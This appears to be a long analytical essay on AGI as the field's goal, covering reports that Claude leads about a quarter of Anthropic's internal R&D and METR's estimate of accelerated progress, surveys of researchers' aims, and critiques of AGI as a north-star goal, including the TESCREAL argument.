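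*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and separate copies of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. Over 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, and none was rated as fully autonomous.

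People therefore still set the goals, at least at the level of the request. It is less clear how much they decide, since a request could be as broad as "make this model better at chemistry" or as narrow as "rerun this test with twice the data". Another weakness is that Anthropic used its own model, Claude, as the judge, and Claude may misjudge how much a person contributed in a conversation it had no access to. The rise since February is more convincing than the exact level, if the raters applied the same standard to both months. The rise could reflect better models, better software around them, or staff who learned to delegate more.

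The share of work that AI leads doesn't show whether the work goes faster. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on test results, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's calculation, which compared how fast an index of many benchmarks grew from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it has grown since. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

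Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this figure very uncertain. Taken literally, it means that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9. METR is confident that growth in computing doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

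Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such compounding would be Good's feedback loop, but METR's comparison of two periods can't show whether it is happening. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June. Both can be true if AI is taking over the reviewing. If people have to keep doing it, review will limit the gains in the way Demirer and colleagues describe.

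METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, on which Kapoor and colleagues agree that progress has been rapid. Doubling the pace on these tasks does not necessarily double the pace of research that requires judgment about what to try.

Anthropic is also an unusual user of its own models, because it can train the next one on records of its own work. A firm that rents the model has more to gain from an assistant that learns on the job.

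## Surveys and social studies of the researchers who pursue the goal

Charters and product announcements record what a few companies want, but AI researchers as a whole may want something else. Most surveys of researchers have covered when AGI will arrive, not whether anyone should be aiming for it.

### What researchers say they want

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American association, ran the survey that comes closest to asking about aims. For a report on the future of AI research, it asked its whole community about 17 topics, and 475 people replied (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. A fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

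*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a survey finding that 77% of respondents put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", and that 23% put AGI first.

That choice is lopsided, so the result is weak evidence that researchers reject AGI as the main goal. Hardly anyone wants a system whose risks outweigh its benefits, and a researcher who hopes to build a safe AGI has to choose between safety and AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% also opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms exist. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% ranked AGI second and still opposed a pause. They did not all necessarily favor AGI, since RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) suggests that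 some thought nobody could enforce a halt.

The questions about reasoning are fairer because respondents rated general and specialized work separately. Of those respondents, 89% called a focus on human-level reasoning valuable or essential, and 92% said the same of reasoning within particular domains. Evidently most of these researchers don't see the two as competing unless asked to choose.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a body. The percentages for the ethics questions, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, fit a group of about 160 people. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presents the AGI answers as the views of all 475 respondents, which is probably wrong. The people who chose to answer questions about AGI are also likely to have stronger opinions on it than their colleagues,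 in either direction.

In the survey's most quoted result, which concerns forecasts rather than aims, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before models wrote the proofs and mastered the unfamiliar games of 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to what researchers expect now. The panel's reasons are more relevant to the two-part goal. According to The Decoder, the shortcomings the panel listed included the inability to learn continuously and the lack of a lasting memory for events.

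### Larger samples and the people who don't reply

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and analyzed 4,260 replies. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the replies they analyzed came from 4.3% of the people invited.

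In the survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had very different machines in mind. People can also think AGI is inevitable without wanting it. Still, those who considered it inevitable were much more likely to say that developers should build AI as quickly as possible. They were also less likely to name hype as their main worry (2%, against 10% of those who disagreed).

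An earlier report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its findings. That wording is rather strong, given that barely half agreed. On government funding, researchers clearly favored health care and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. These preferences concern the uses of AI, which either a general system or a collection of narrow ones could serve.

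Small changes in a survey question's wording can greatly change how researchers answer it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of full automation of every occupation until 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain if both answers reflect one settled opinion. Questions about aims are probably just as sensitive to wording. "Should machines be able to learn anything a person can?" would surely get a warmer response than "Should machines be able to do everyone's job?"

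A large sample doesn't prevent self-selection either. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reproduce the letter they sent to the 100 most cited people in the field for a survey that preceded Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. They wrote that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if "nearly everybody" replied, and they urged those who found the exercise misguided to take part anyway. But the letter's opening was leading, because it described intelligent machines as the field's "original goals".

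Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that such surveys tend to attract people who get less email or are keen to be heard. She also objected that the organizers had left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise assume some self-selection in their own results.

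The surveys therefore give no reliable figure for how many researchers treat broad, self-teaching AI as their main target. They do show that opinion is divided and that many researchers support work on AGI without putting it first.

### The case against a single goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want the field to give up the idea altogether. The sixteen researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, work at universities, companies and nonprofits. They object to treating AGI as the single aim that guides the whole field and identify six problems that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

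Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the familiar term "AGI" hides disagreement. Two laboratories can both say they are building AGI and mean different machines. The researchers don't object to contested ideas as such. People in the field also disagree about privacy and fairness, but they generally know that they disagree and argue about the values involved. With AGI, the shared name makes that argument seem unnecessary.

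Vague goals also weaken experiments, because a claim can't be tested until someone has said what result would count against it. In one of their examples, researchers treated a model's ability to link objects to a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether it resembled the human faculty. They also describe how a team can try things until something works, then report the result as though it had tested a hypothesis stated in advance, which is easier when the hypothesis is vague.

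Much of the trouble comes from the word "general", for which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings in machine learning, including doing many tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with data unlike the training data, accepting many kinds of input, and performing in ways that people find surprising. They say that a team that promises generality without choosing among these meanings takes on "generality debt", because somebody will have to make the choice later, when it will be harder. The term is adapted from "technical debt", which engineers use for shortcuts in software that cause extra work later.

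Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that definitions of AGI contain hidden values. OpenAI's charter makes economic output the measure of success, and few people think that is the only thing worth having. They also criticize Legg and Hutter's formula for presenting intelligence as a purely technical matter. This is fair, since the formula gives more weight to simple environments, and that weighting is a choice.

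Money and luck can then decide which goal wins. Their example is the decades when researchers neglected neural networks while companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. The example partly works against them, because expert systems were narrow tools with specific purposes, so specific goals can evidently win for bad reasons too. They are also "somewhat skeptical" of Chollet's ARC tests, which they think have become another leaderboard for companies to chase.

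The last problem is exclusion. A goal that rewards scale favors the few companies that can afford it, and a small group designs a machine meant to serve everyone. Researchers seem open to some other disciplines. Of the AAAI respondents who chose the questions on embodiment, 80% thought it helpful to learn about the subject from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy. But according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, AI researchers pay no attention to social science research, even though they want AI to reflect human values.

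Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue many specific goals, that a wider range of people choose them, and that computing power be spread more evenly among those people. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal makes clear whom the technology is for, but it is vaguer than AGI, and people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about intelligence.

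Their causal claim is the weakest part of their case. They document bad benchmarks, inflated claims and unequal resources, but they don't compare research aimed at AGI with other AI research to see whether these problems are worse there. The AAAI survey offers some indirect support. Gizmodo reports that 79% of respondents thought public perceptions of AI don't match reality, 90% said the mismatch hinders research, and 74% of that group agreed that hype drives the direction of research. But these are researchers' impressions of their field, and they concern hype about AI in general, not just AGI.

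### A distant destination

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss the reply that researchers could keep AGI and define it better, as Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do. They admit they can't rule this out, but argue that a single unifying goal conflicts with having many goals, and that careful definitions do little to change what the public hears. The people who claimed AGI in September 2026 ignored Morris and colleagues' grades, which supports the second point.

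Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defended vagueness about the goal of AGI in June 2026 by comparing its pursuit to a road trip. Someone driving from New York to California can put off choosing between Los Angeles and San Francisco for well over a thousand miles. Irving argued that a distant goal can coordinate people's work, and that being vague about it does little harm while it is far away.

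This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody can define AGI exactly, but it works only while the possible goals call for roughly the same research. For years, larger models trained on more text became both broader and better at learning from context, so people who cared about breadth and people who cared about learning could pursue the same work. They now have more reason to pursue different work. A company that relies on frequent retraining will spend its money differently from Oak Lab, which wants agents that keep learning.

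Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, told Science News in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that because the goal is so poorly defined, there is "no roadmap for reaching it, nor reliable way to identify it". The lack of a reliable way to identify AGI mattered little in 2002, when no system was close, but it matters a great deal once contracts depend on AGI and executives say it has arrived.

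### Why the goal took hold

Explanations of the goal's popularity mix well-documented events with guesses about motives. The events include the choice of a new name, the first AGI conference in 2008 and the 2009 road-map workshop. Pei Wang, who helped organize the conference, told Fast Company Middle East that mainstream research had turned away from AI's original ambition. He said the "G" was a signal to those who "still want to do the big thing" and who wanted to build a thinking machine rather than tools.

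Musser also portrays the early AGI researchers as iconoclasts under a common banner. Goertzel's memories of ridicule have some support from outside the movement. According to the ethics chapter of AAAI's report, led by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, AI researchers learned from several funding collapses to avoid speculating about the future. Many people in machine learning wouldn't even call their work "artificial intelligence", and philosophers such as Bostrom took over the speculation. In that climate, openly wanting a thinking machine set a person apart. It is a matter of interpretation whether feeling like dissenters drew people to the goal or only comforted those who already had it.

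One large goal may also attract money and staff better than many small ones. A promise to build a machine that can do anything is easier to explain to an investor or a talented student than a long list of worthwhile projects. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, citing Summerfield, say that people often embrace AGI because they want a unifying vision for the field. They add that interested parties can associate the term with utopia or disaster to support their calls for "more power and resources". In their chapter, Conitzer and Russell mention a similar suspicion, that companies stress extreme outcomes to make their work seem important, but they wonder whether a company gains by suggesting that its product could end humanity.

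Musser writes that the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment, but investors may have spent that money because they expected revenue from chatbots and coding tools. Testing which explanation is right would require comparing how much money similar laboratories raised, and whom they hired, with and without AGI among their stated aims.

Popular culture may also have helped. Melanie Mitchell, who studies human and machine intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025) that many people in AI described the computer in *Star Trek*, which could answer any question correctly and concisely, as their north star. As she describes it, that computer has great breadth but nothing to learn, because it already knows everything. Self-teaching must have entered the goal from elsewhere, such as Turing's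 child machine.

### Moving the line

Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance to keep the two apart. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar complaint to Fast Company Middle East. He thought people twenty years earlier would happily have accepted that GPT-4 had general intelligence comparable to a human's, because it could answer almost any question sensibly.

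The standard for what counts as intelligence has changed, and the change is best documented for chess. The reason is open to interpretation. People may have been too proud to share the label with machines. Melanie Mitchell attributes the change to what researchers learned. They had assumed that chess, speech recognition and conversation each required general intelligence, then found that machines could manage them without it.

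She is clearly right about chess, since Deep Blue could do nothing else. Conversation is a harder case, because the systems that mastered it could also do many other things. Finding the machines unimpressive isn't enough reason to drop conversation as a test now. Someone who does so should be able to name an ability that people expected to come with conversation and that the machines still lack, and lasting memory is a reasonable candidate.

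Companies now have a reason to loosen the definition of AGI. In January 2025, Mitchell predicted that people would try to "redefine it into existence" because the term had so much cachet. Brockman's announcement twenty months later was slightly different, since it used no definition, but it has much the same effect.

### The charge of a eugenic inheritance

In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a group of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

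Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was also president of the British Eugenics Society. As more recent evidence, they cite a 2002 paper on threats to humanity in which Bostrom included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. They also point to wealthy supporters of these movements who put money into AGI companies.

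The concept of intelligence has its own connection to eugenics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", pioneered the measurement of mental ability, and Spearman built on Galton's work in his own work on the general factor of intelligence. Goertzel liked the name AGI partly because it recalled that factor. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and the first version of their paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics that also discussed average IQ differences between racial groups.

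These links are real, but inferring the motives of people who build AI from them requires interpretation. Galton also developed the statistics of correlation, which critics of intelligence testing use as freely as its defenders. Turing and the Dartmouth group described machines that could learn and had wide abilities, but they didn't propose to rank people, and a checklist of tasks for a machine doesn't depend on a general factor of intelligence. In a 2023 reply to an earlier statement of the argument, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that it lumps together movements with very different politics.

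Human extinction is a central worry for longtermists, but only 3% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. This is a little evidence that ordinary researchers don't share these movements' priorities. Founders and funders might share them, and they have far more say than researchers do over what companies build.

Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument from engineering, which doesn't depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which for a bridge include a load limit. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarize the point, such testing is hard to do for a system whose makers advertise it as able to learn and act in any environment.

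### What "general" means to people who study minds

Melanie Mitchell dislikes the term AGI, partly because it assumes people have general intelligence. She told Science Friday that humans have "very specific kinds of intelligence" suited to the environments they live in. LeCun says much the same, but he uses the point to argue for specialized machines, while Mitchell is mainly interested in what intelligence is.

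She explained that AI researchers first used "general" for any system that goes beyond one narrow task. Companies later extended it to everything a person can do, then limited it to "cognitive" tasks, which excludes physical work such as plumbing. Cognitive scientists are more likely to see intelligence as a collection of abilities that vary between people and between species. When psychologists use the word "general", they usually mean the statistical factor in people's test scores.

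In a 2024 essay in *Science*, Mitchell traced the disagreement to different views of intelligence. Many AI researchers treat intelligence as skill at reaching goals, which a machine could have in any amount without a body. Researchers who study people and animals doubt that thinking can be separated so neatly from bodies, emotions and social life.

The strongest version of that doubt now looks wrong, since models without bodies solve research problems in physics and mathematics. A weaker version is still plausible. Three-quarters of the AAAI respondents who chose to answer the questions on embodiment thought it important for the future of AI research, although people who choose that topic are likely to think it important.

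Mitchell also counted self-awareness as part of intelligence, and said in early 2025 that ChatGPT had no sense of whether its statements were true. That gap has narrowed, since some newer models decline most of the questions they would get wrong. Her point about separating the cognitive from the physical is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what the goal includes. An AI researcher can call a machine general if it handles any task that arrives as text, pictures or sound, while a cognitive scientist may see it as an unusually capable specialist in tasks that someone else has already put into that form.
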